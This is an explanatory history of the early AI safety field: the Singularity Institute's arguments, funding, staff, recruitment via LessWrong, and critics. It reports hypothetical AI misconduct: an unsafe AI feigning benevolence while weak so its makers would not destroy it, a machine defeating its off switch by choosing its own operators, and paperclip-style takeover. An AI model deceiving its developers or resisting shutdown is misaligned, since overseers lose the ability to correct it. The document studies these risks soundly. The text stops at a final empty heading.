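# The early AI safety community: how a few small organisations began the field, how it grew, and whether starting early was worthwhile

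## What the worry was and what AI could do around 2010

AI safety is work meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, especially by escaping human control. Around 2010, a few dozen people worked on it. Many lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, near a small charity called the Singularity Institute, and others worked at the University of Oxford. They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. No such AI existed, but they thought a badly designed one would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

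Whether it made sense to start so early depends partly on how good their argument was and partly on how little others were doing about the problem.

### The argument

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) set out the Singularity Institute's case in a few pages for readers new to the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found the institute ten years earlier. In January 2011, Anna Salamon of the institute and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, produced an even shorter version. Together, the two documents give every step of the argument, and a critic can dispute any one of them.

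The worry begins with the claim that people can build AGI. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) claimed only that broadly human-level AI may arrive this century. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to build it, so nobody could be confident that it would arrive within a few decades, but they didn't rule that out. AI researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty before, most famously when they planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, but those missed forecasts do not prove that AGI will never be built.

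The early community also worried about how quickly AI might improve. An AGI would be software, so its owners could copy it, run it on faster hardware and test altered versions of it. Once it became better than its programmers at designing AI, it could improve itself repeatedly, with each improvement helping it make the next. The community called the extreme case a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that would be too fast for people to respond. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that later improvements get harder because the easiest come first, but they expected the factors speeding up progress to outweigh this. Salamon and Bostrom agreed, and thought the range of slower scenarios was comparatively small.

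Neither document supports that judgement with a measurement. Salamon and Bostrom argued from history. They estimated that early humanity took about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the modern world economy does it every ninety minutes. They concluded only that today's pace of innovation does not guarantee a similar pace after AGI. That is a fair inference, but much weaker than a reason to expect a hard takeoff.

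The third claim is that a powerful AI would pursue some goal. Salamon and Bostrom gave two reasons. First, people already build systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose the action whose result scores best, because such systems are useful, and people will hand over more decisions as the systems improve. Second, a system that chooses actions to increase some quantity will, other things equal, build more powerful systems that increase the same quantity, so the goal persists through rounds of redesign. This is probably the most disputable step in the argument. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden et al. (2023) pointed out that humans are the most generally intelligent creatures known and do not obviously maximise anything. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require a single goal pursued without limit, though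 AGI may still work that way.

The worry drew its force from the claim that most goals are harmful if a powerful enough system pursues them. Even without malice, an AI with almost any aim could find another use for the energy, land and materials that humans need to survive. Salamon and Bostrom compared this with the way people cleared forests because they wanted the land, not because they hated trees. In 2003, Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent system with the trivial task of making as many paperclips as possible. It would do best by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory and stopping anyone who tried to interfere. Capping the number does not obviously help. Burden et al. explain that a system told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it would have reason to take over the planet to keep counting.

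Testing might not expose the problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it was weak, so that its makers would not destroy it before it achieved its goal. If so, developers have to get the goal right before they build the system, because they cannot count on correcting it later.

The institute called an AI with the right goal "Friendly AI". Researchers now speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the task hard but not hopeless, because an AI with good goals should choose to keep them if it can foresee the effects of rewriting itself. They compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die. The hard part is specifying good goals. Human values are complicated, people cannot list them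 by introspection, and they change over time. In their example, an AI built to the moral standards of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The proposed remedy was for the AI to learn values by watching people and asking them questions, instead of following rules that had seemed sensible to its programmers.

Outsiders had reason to doubt the worry. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees had placed the best-known writers on a coming "singularity", Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe. Burden et al. call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the early speculation had no formal theory or observations to support it. By 2010 Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others had supplied some theory, mostly from the study of rational choice, but they still had no observations.

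### Forerunners

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage probably take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its central term, "intelligence explosion". Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit that condition, as in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The paper opens with Good's claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but in *Some future social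 repercussions of computers* (1970) he also proposed that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, collected the relevant passages under a pen name in a timeline of early ideas (lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also saw that an off switch might fail, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose ones who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was the first organisation devoted to the problem, thirty years after Good's proposal.

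### What AI systems could do

No AI system in 2010 resembled the machine in the argument. The most famous of the period was Watson, a question-answering program that beat the two best human champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Over two matches it won $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, more than two dozen people spent five years on it, and it filled a room with 90 servers. Watson ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, raised its confidence when several of them reached the same answer, and buzzed in only if its confidence was high enough. Asked in the first match for a US city whose airports have Second World War names, it wrongly answered Toronto. Watson was an impressive feat of engineering, but it was built for one kind of question and had no aims in the world that its designers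 could get right or wrong.

Machine vision was more basic. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths adjust as it processes examples. In 2012 a team from Google and Stanford presented one that had learned to detect cats without anyone telling it what a cat was. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one still image from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network to reconstruct the images, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. They checked whether any single unit had come to respond to particular things. The best unit for cats distinguished cat faces from other images with 74.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%, because that share of the test images contained no cat.

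One of the largest neural networks then in existence was ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing the same answer. On a harder test, naming the object in a photograph from about 22,000 categories, the network reached 15.8% accuracy after further training on labelled pictures. This was a large advance on the previous best of 9.3%.

The result that changed the field came later in 2012, in an annual contest built on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories, and a program made an error only if all five of its guesses were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), the organisers' own account, gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural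 network, one with many layers, and cut the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%. A year later the vast majority of teams had switched to deep networks.

People were still far better. One person who had practised on 500 images got 5.1% wrong, but a second with less practice got 12.0% wrong, so "human level" here meant the score of one well-practised person. The gap had closed by 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, while cautioning that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate for 2017 as 2.25%, after which the organisers retired that part of the contest.

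The breakthrough did not fit well with the Singularity Institute's expectations. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. But neural networks were decades old by 2012, and much of what had changed was that researchers could now run large ones on fast chips with plenty of data. The 2010 paper did, though, also list better hardware and enormous datasets among the reasons AI might arrive sooner than people thought.

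In 2010 a reasonable person could conclude from the best AI systems available that work on AI safety could wait. As of late 2026, general-purpose AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Who worked on the problem

Very few organisations thought otherwise. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, names three that people founded between 2000 and 2012.

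| Organisation | City | Founded | Rough size by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) | San Francisco Bay Area | 2000 | A handful of staff, plus visiting fellows |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | A small academic group, with AI one subject among several |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | No central office; United States | 2011 | Two founders, with AI one risk among several |

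A fourth, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was only getting started. The chronology puts its launch in 2013. Rees, the sceptic about the singularity, was one of its founders.

In accounts of this period, "San Francisco" is shorthand for the wider Bay Area, a ring of cities around the bay that includes Silicon Valley. The Singularity Institute moved around within this area. Its address was in Palo Alto, at the southern end, according to the heading of a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). Its 2010 paper gives San Francisco as the place of publication, and its address was in Berkeley by the time of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Oxford was the second centre, and the two groups shared ideas and sometimes wrote together, as in the abstract by Salamon and Bostrom.

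### What one more researcher is worth

The field's small size matters because each dollar or worker added to a field usually achieves less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The good that one more dollar or worker does, given what people are already spending, is called its marginal value. It can differ greatly from the importance of the problem as a whole. When ten people proofread a book in turn, for example, the first catches most of the errors, the second finds some that remain, and the tenth may find almost nothing, even though the book is just as important as before.

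This was a reason to start work on AI safety early, in 2010. A field of twenty people has probably left obvious questions unstudied, and a new researcher might take one up. Once thousands of people work in the field, a newcomer is more likely to repeat or slightly refine someone else's work.

But in 2010 nobody had an AGI, or anything close to one, to examine. The first money in a field can achieve little if it arrives before there is useful work to fund. Yudkowsky and colleagues partly agreed. They expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI drew nearer, so they recommended spending on things whose benefits would compound, such as starting research programmes and attracting outside talent. They also said their institute was too small to do all the needed research itself.

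Assessing the early work and funding also means considering what would have happened without them. If university researchers would have taken up the same questions a few years later anyway, the early donors paid for a head start, and the value of their money depends on what that head start made possible.

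## The Singularity Institute: its money, staff and work up to 2012

The Singularity Institute, the oldest of these organisations, began with a plan to build AI. The evidence of what its very small budget paid for is unusually good, because as a US charity it had to file accounts every year, and by 2012 its staff and critics were arguing in public about how well it had used its money.

### From building AI to making it safe

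Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with two donors, the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had already proposed an institution to help bring about the singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*. Once the institution existed, he expected a private research team to design a "seed AI", an initial program able to improve itself.

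At first he thought he should build a superintelligence quickly. He reasoned that if moral truths exist, it would probably discover them, and if they don't, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than this one. The flaw is that a machine can work out what people value without sharing those values.

Yudkowsky saw this only gradually, between roughly 2000 and 2003 according to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby). In 2000 he began to think full-time about how to give an AI a morality, as he recounts in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, but at first he considered Friendly AI only a contingency plan, according to the summary of his essays in *Rationality Reading Group*. A year later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. Safety was by then part of the project to build an AI. In late 2002 he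 looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and recognised how badly he had gone wrong, as he recalled six years later in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

The institute's project to build an AI had made little progress. Its first large piece was Flare, a programming language intended for AI work, which the institute started in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and bright programmers. The institute probably lost little by giving up its plan to build an AI soon, because it had never assembled a team that could do it.

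By 2005 the institute's output was mostly about the dangers of AI and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky had published a proposal for what a safe AI should aim at and was writing chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes. Staff were giving talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.

The change was only partial. The institute kept its original declared purpose until 2007, and the new one still included developing AGI, now "safe, stable, and self-modifying". In 2008 it helped start OpenCog, a general AI project led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. As late as 2011 the staff hoped to assemble a team one day to build a Friendly AI. They had stopped trying to build one soon, and had come to think that they first needed a theory of how to make it safe.

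### Income and spending

A LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate wrote the most careful outside review of the institute's early accounts. *SIAI* (2011), titled with the initials of the institute's name at the time, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, goes through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. The institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and did not put its officers on salaries until 2006.

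The institute's income also began to grow that year. The investor Peter Thiel offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000 in a drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and then joined the institute's board of advisors. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. *SIAI* reports surprise that the institute depended so heavily on a few large donors instead of the expected broad base of small ones. It also identifies some careless bookkeeping. No money was missing, but the opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 too low, apparently because someone had left part of the previous year's programme costs out of one section of the form. The institute took in more than it spent every year except 2008, but it never had enough saved to cover a year's costs.

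In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several of the staff and published his notes. They put total spending at around $500,000 a year and income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. The four full-time employees in the notes earned modest salaries for the Bay Area:

| Employee | Role | Approximate yearly salary |
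|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher and co-founder | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Researcher | $36,000 |

Visiting fellows lived and worked with the staff for a few months, in a programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Most fellows got only room and board, while three people connected with the programme also received $1,500 a month. A year of the programme and the four salaries come to $406,000, which leaves less than $100,000 of the estimated budget for everything else.

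These rough estimates turned out to be low. Willey later wrote to Karnofsky that receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher in 2010. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects figures from the later tax filings, shows how much higher they were.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
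| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |

The Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference, probably explains part of the difference. Its ticket sales and sponsorship roughly covered its costs, so it raised both income and spending. The income for 2012 and 2013 also includes about $700,000 from selling assets, which the institute couldn't count on repeating. Adding the 2009 budget of $541,080 gives a total of about $3.5 million for the four years to the end of 2012.

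### What the staff did

Only part of this money paid for research on AI safety. According to Karnofsky's notes, in early 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books for a general audience. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Two other researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, were preparing work for a conference on AGI. The fellows were modelling what "friendliness" in an AI might mean, and spending some time on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Vassar was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", in which experts would sort out confused scientific literatures, such as the one on diet. This project would not have addressed AI directly, but the staff thought its success would show that they were good at making sense of the world.

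The theoretical work centred on decision theory, the formal study of how a rational agent should choose between actions. The staff mainly wanted to know how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. Yudkowsky's comparison with Gandhi doesn't show how to write a program that reliably keeps its goal, and the institute wanted a mathematical answer before anyone built such a system.

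Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute late in 2011, said it had produced "very few" peer-reviewed publications before then. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists six key publications from its first ten years, three of them from 2009 and 2010. For 2009, *SIAI* reproduces a list of five papers and five talks. Four of the papers, on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics, went to conferences on computing and philosophy. De Blanc wrote the fifth, on the mathematics of how an idealised AI would weigh uncertain outcomes. That year Yudkowsky also finished his long series of essays, and the institute opened the blog LessWrong and a website where visitors could build their own forecasts of future technology.

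In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on activities other than AI or the theory of making it safe, including blog posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. The institute justified these activities by calling the community around them a critical source of funding and talent, and it hoped that the books would reach the technical researchers it needed. This was a reasonable plan for a new field with almost nobody in it, but its success depended on who later joined, which nobody could judge from the institute's publications in 2011.

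When Karnofsky said in the interview that he saw few impressive achievements, the staff replied that they had often changed direction, and gave the Flare language as an example. Flare might have impressed people, they said, but Yudkowsky had decided that it was the wrong problem to solve. Changing course was sensible if he was right, but donors had already paid for two years of work on a language that the institute never used.

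### The theft

In November 2009 Willey, who had arrived as an intern two months earlier, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, or 22% of the year's budget. The 2010 filing implies that the institute began that year with net assets of about $170,000, so the theft left it with roughly two-fifths less in reserve than it would otherwise have had.

Karnofsky called the loss a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and complained that the institute had never explained it properly in public. Vassar had emailed supporters about it in December 2009, but said that the legal case limited what he could disclose. One person close to the fellows programme recalled that the institute already had an accountant, whom it shared with two other charities and who cost it about $33,000 a year. Colleagues would have expected the accountant to notice the loss, the same person said.

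Readers commenting on *SIAI* argued about whether the theft reflected on the institute's real work. One thought donors should worry if a group that might someday hold dangerous AI code could not protect a bank account. Another replied that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate from the rest of the organisation and that he was, if anything, too secretive about it. The theft is better evidence about the institute's management than about its research, but donors funded both.

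The institute responded by making Willey its chief compliance officer in December 2009 and chief operating officer the following April. It also pressed criminal charges, gave board members online access to its bank accounts and had them review transactions at monthly meetings. By May 2012 it had won court judgments for much of the money and was still pursuing the rest.

### No immediate plans for more money

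Karnofsky also asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do substantially more. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They wanted a small surplus so that they could hire promising people who came along, and they were thinking of improving the house where they lived and worked. Vassar's group of experts, which might not belong to the institute, also needed money. But the staff said that if they ever had the theory and the team to start building a Friendly AI, the project could cost several million dollars a year.

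This was a discouraging answer for a donor asking what one more dollar would do. AI safety had very little money in total, yet the only organisation devoted entirely to it had no particular use for more.

Six months later, the Singularity Institute said that if its yearly fundraising rose by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for students who had done well in mathematics and computing olympiads, offer large prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. It did not give a cost for any of these. Karnofsky was still dissatisfied in January 2012, when he wrote in a comment under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that the staff had first implied that they had no room for more funding and then that they did, without showing interest in explaining the details to him.

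Judging by the list, they probably found the question difficult because the institute was short of people it wanted to hire, and money could help with that only slowly. Two more researchers would have cost between $72,000 and $160,000 a year at the salaries the institute was then paying. Most of the extra money would have gone to finding talented people or persuading them to try the work.

### Reforms, and the argument about them

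Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, with no management experience. He later wrote that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the organisation from the inside.

Some improvements had started before him. Willey had set up monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. Vassar, as president, signed the strategic plan of August 2011. Its goals included written job descriptions, work logs, independently audited accounts and a line of credit to cover recurring cash shortages when the institute had to pay staff or rent event space.

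In May 2012, replying to Karnofsky's criticism, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since the previous September. The institute's donor database, previously missing or badly broken, now worked. The institute published monthly progress reports and tracked the cost of its main projects. It had merged its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly, and had begun to follow its accountant's advice, which it had previously ignored. Newcomers could now read a short, plain online introduction to the case for AI risk, instead of having to choose between an academic chapter and more than a million words of essays. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a basic level of organisation.

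Before these reforms, the institute's leaders had taught other people to think rationally but had not applied the same habit to running their own office. Gerard (2012), in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, quotes Muehlhauser's account of solving almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before and doing what they said. When he telephoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Many of the reforms came from a beginner's guide to running a charity. Several had cost almost nothing, and Muehlhauser concluded that lack of money had not been the barrier to many of them.

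His colleagues disagreed with parts of this. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said donations had kept it alive until it found someone who could, and had let it take the risk of paying Muehlhauser before anyone knew he would become director. The person who remembered the accountant also remembered Salamon reading beginners' guides to management and personal productivity, though not to running charities. The same person recalled several attempts at a strategic plan, which together took at least 400 hours before the staff gave up. Yudkowsky told Gerard that he had read that same guide to charities in 2000, while founding the institute. If so, the institute had the advice available from the beginning but lacked somebody to carry it out.

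Gerard, who had watched several small charities struggle, including two connected with Wikipedia, thought the institute was fairly typical. In his view it had, like many charities, got little done in about ten years, and rich supporters such as Thiel had kept it going. He also thought such a charity can do harm, because it appears to have claimed its subject and so may discourage others from starting something better.

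Muehlhauser's and Yudkowsky's accounts are compatible. The early money was not well managed, and better managers could have got more research and a sounder organisation from the same sum. But the money also kept the institute going until it improved, which was valuable only if nobody else would have done the same work. Gerard's warning would matter more if the institute had deterred a rival group, but there is little sign of such a group in AI safety before 2012, apart from the Oxford academics with whom it cooperated.

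The institute then shed its activities other than research. In 2012 it spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality, and Vassar left to co-found a medical advice company. In December Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it was acquiring the Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Some supporters had found the old name embarrassing because many people associated the word "singularity" with cranks. The new mission statement put research first but kept the option of building a safe superintelligent AI "as necessary". Without the Summit, spending fell by almost half in 2013, and MIRI ended the year with enough reserves to cover about two and a half more years at that rate.

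## LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and why the group gathered in the Bay Area

The Singularity Institute probably needed suitable people more than money. It looked for them mainly among Yudkowsky's readers and people who came to its events, and many of those it reached ended up living near San Francisco.

### Overcoming Bias, the Sequences and LessWrong

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people reason badly and how they could do better. Yudkowsky wrote for it regularly, and by 2009 he had finished a long series of essays called the Sequences. Most are about thinking in general, such as how much to change your mind in response to new evidence, or how to choose between uncertain outcomes. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, his posts became the seed material for LessWrong, which the institute opened in 2009 as a forum where readers could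 also write. The rationalist community is the network of people who read and wrote for the two sites.

LessWrong's essays about reasoning recruited people to work on AI, and an argument in the comments under a 2010 GiveWell post shows how this could happen. One reader referred another to a set of LessWrong essays called "Shut up and multiply", which advised readers to multiply the size of a benefit by its probability and trust the result, even if it feels wrong. By that rule, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth as much as saving ten people for certain. Another reader, Paul Crowley, applied the same reasoning to existential risk. He wrote that anyone who wants the largest total benefit will struggle to see how even the best charity for people alive today could match one that reduced the risk slightly. Ian Turner replied that this holds only if the charity's work is effective, since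 it might bring about the disaster it was trying to prevent. The essays did not answer Turner's objection, but a reader who had absorbed them was already used to taking small chances of huge outcomes seriously.

*SIAI*, the outside review of the institute's accounts, shows how one LessWrong reader became a donor. The reviewer first promised on the site to pay for one person to attend the institute's short rationality camp, then downloaded the institute's tax filings to see whether to give more, and decided to do so. The review ends by citing another of Yudkowsky's essays, "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", and urging donors to announce their gifts on LessWrong so that others would know they were not alone.

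Yudkowsky also reached people through fiction. In his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tests his teachers' spells by experiment. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say that this story and his writing on existential risk helped them decide to join the field. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023) follows one such reader, Sonia Joseph, who discovered the story at 14 and read it four times in her teens. It led her to Yudkowsky's other work and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. In 2019, soon after finishing a degree in neuroscience, she moved to the Bay Area to work in AI research. Individual accounts like hers show how people came to the field this way, but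 can't be used to estimate what share of researchers did.

### The Summit, the fellows and the workshops

The Singularity Summit was for people who preferred a conference to long essays. The institute founded it in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and held it at Stanford that year, in San Francisco in 2007, in San Jose in 2008 and in New York in 2009. The talks covered emerging technology in general, so the audience was much broader than the few people worried about AI.

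The Summit was free to attend until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. The 2007 event cost $101,577, nearly a third of what the institute's three largest donors gave that year. The 2009 Summit was larger than the one before, and the 2010 Summit, reportedly the largest up to then, was the first to make a surplus. Hundreds of thousands of people watched recordings online. *SIAI* argued that if the Summit paid for itself, any donors or researchers it attracted cost the institute nothing. That is true of the money, but the Summit also took staff time, and the institute had only four full-time employees.

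The same author admitted that it is hard to judge a conference whose benefits come later. Meetings at the Summit helped AI companies find funding, which may have mattered more than anything the audience learned from the talks. The institute's efforts also reached Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. In June 2010 he wrote that everything he knew about the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with the institute's president, and that he planned to attend that year's Summit. He did not yet think the institute was a good place to donate.

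The visiting fellows programme was for people already interested. It began in 2009, a year after the institute started taking summer interns, and brought in students from fields related to AI to write papers and talks. One of them, Peter de Blanc, had joined the research staff by early 2011. At least two other people who later worked full-time on AI safety trace their start to the programme. The internships also unexpectedly brought in Amy Willey and Luke Muehlhauser, who together reorganised the institute.

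The least direct of these channels was rationality training, which the institute spun off in 2012 as the Center for Applied Rationality. It taught people to think and decide better, in the hope that some of them would go on to solve important problems. *SIAI* describes its author's offer to pay for a place at the earlier camp, in case it produced a rationalist who solved such a problem. The benefit depended on several uncertain steps, so a donor who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have preferred to pay for a researcher.

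### Why near San Francisco

The institute was a small charity with little money, so it had good reasons not to settle in the Bay Area, one of the most expensive parts of the United States. *SIAI* advised it to move somewhere cheaper, where modest salaries would go further, but the institute stayed.

Rich technology donors explain why the institute could afford to stay in the Bay Area better than they explain why it moved there. It moved in February 2005, ten months before Thiel offered to match other people's donations. It may have moved in the hope of such gifts, but it didn't have them yet. Donors also didn't have to live nearby. The other main funder of the period up to 2012 was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype.

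The supply of likely readers probably mattered more. In *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture*, the Noahpinion blogger, who has lived in the area on and off for 25 years, recalls programmers there reading science fiction, futurist websites and "nerdy forums" in the early 2000s. He traces the rationalists to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1990s. Effective altruism appealed to similar people. In The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman says that a movement built on data appeals more easily to people who already use data to make decisions, such as engineers and software developers. Although people could read a blog from anywhere, a programmer who wanted to meet other readers could move to the Bay Area and easily find a job there.

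Shared houses made the move cheaper. The fellows had already lived with the institute's modestly paid staff. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that when Joseph arrived in 2019, many rationalists and effective altruists lived in communal houses, worked together, invested in one another's companies and socialised mainly with each other. High rents were probably one reason people shared houses, but the houses also attracted newcomers, who could quickly find a room, friends and perhaps a job.

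Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s, partly in Oxford. Its organisations entered AI safety after this community had formed and, according to Noahpinion, after the basic ideas were in place. The movement brought much more money, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's largest funder. By then OpenAI and Anthropic also had offices in San Francisco, so a safety researcher could find employers, funders and colleagues within a few miles. London is the field's other main centre, according to Transformer, so such a community could also grow outside the Bay Area.

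### Studies of the community

Social scientists began to study the community closely once it had money and political influence. Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies, had noticed its members at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley, and thought them close-knit but outside the mainstream. She says in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that she decided to study them in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund.

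*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and her co-authors, examines how this community maintains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the close observation of how a group behaves. Ahmed's team studied online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

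This fits the history of LessWrong well, and explains how a small group could keep growing without university departments. But the student is hypothetical, and Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine other communities in depth. Physicists also recruit students, read one another's papers and award prizes, so we can't tell from the study how unusual AI safety is. When someone posted the paper on LessWrong, a reader complained that they couldn't find its main point.

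*From paperclips to bombs* sorts 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment by how they present the danger. The posts come from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the study can detect a change over time, though only on one website.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement, make a more sweeping argument about where the ideas came from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies:

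- transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology
- extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, related visions of a technological future
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the values behind the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. It also argues that the movement's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread, and that talk of "safety" helps AI developers evade accountability. Torres told Hendrix that profit alone can't explain the leading AI companies, because some of their founders were committed to these ideas before there was much money in AGI.

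The historical link between AI safety and transhumanism is well supported. *Timeline of AI safety*, a neutral chronology, describes the two as closely tied before 2013 and says they separated afterwards. This history is weaker evidence of what people believe now. A person can worry that AI will kill people without wanting to improve the human species, and Torres accepts that many employees of the AI companies reject the wider vision or have never heard of it. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time at the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, met someone who thought superintelligent AIs were more worth preserving than people, but she told Qureshi that she didn't think this belief was common in the AI companies.

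The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors said that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher because they discussed power, and that the contributors helped review each other's work. This is the sort of closed reviewing that critics object to in AI safety, though it does not make the papers wrong.

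### Criticisms, and what the community says in reply

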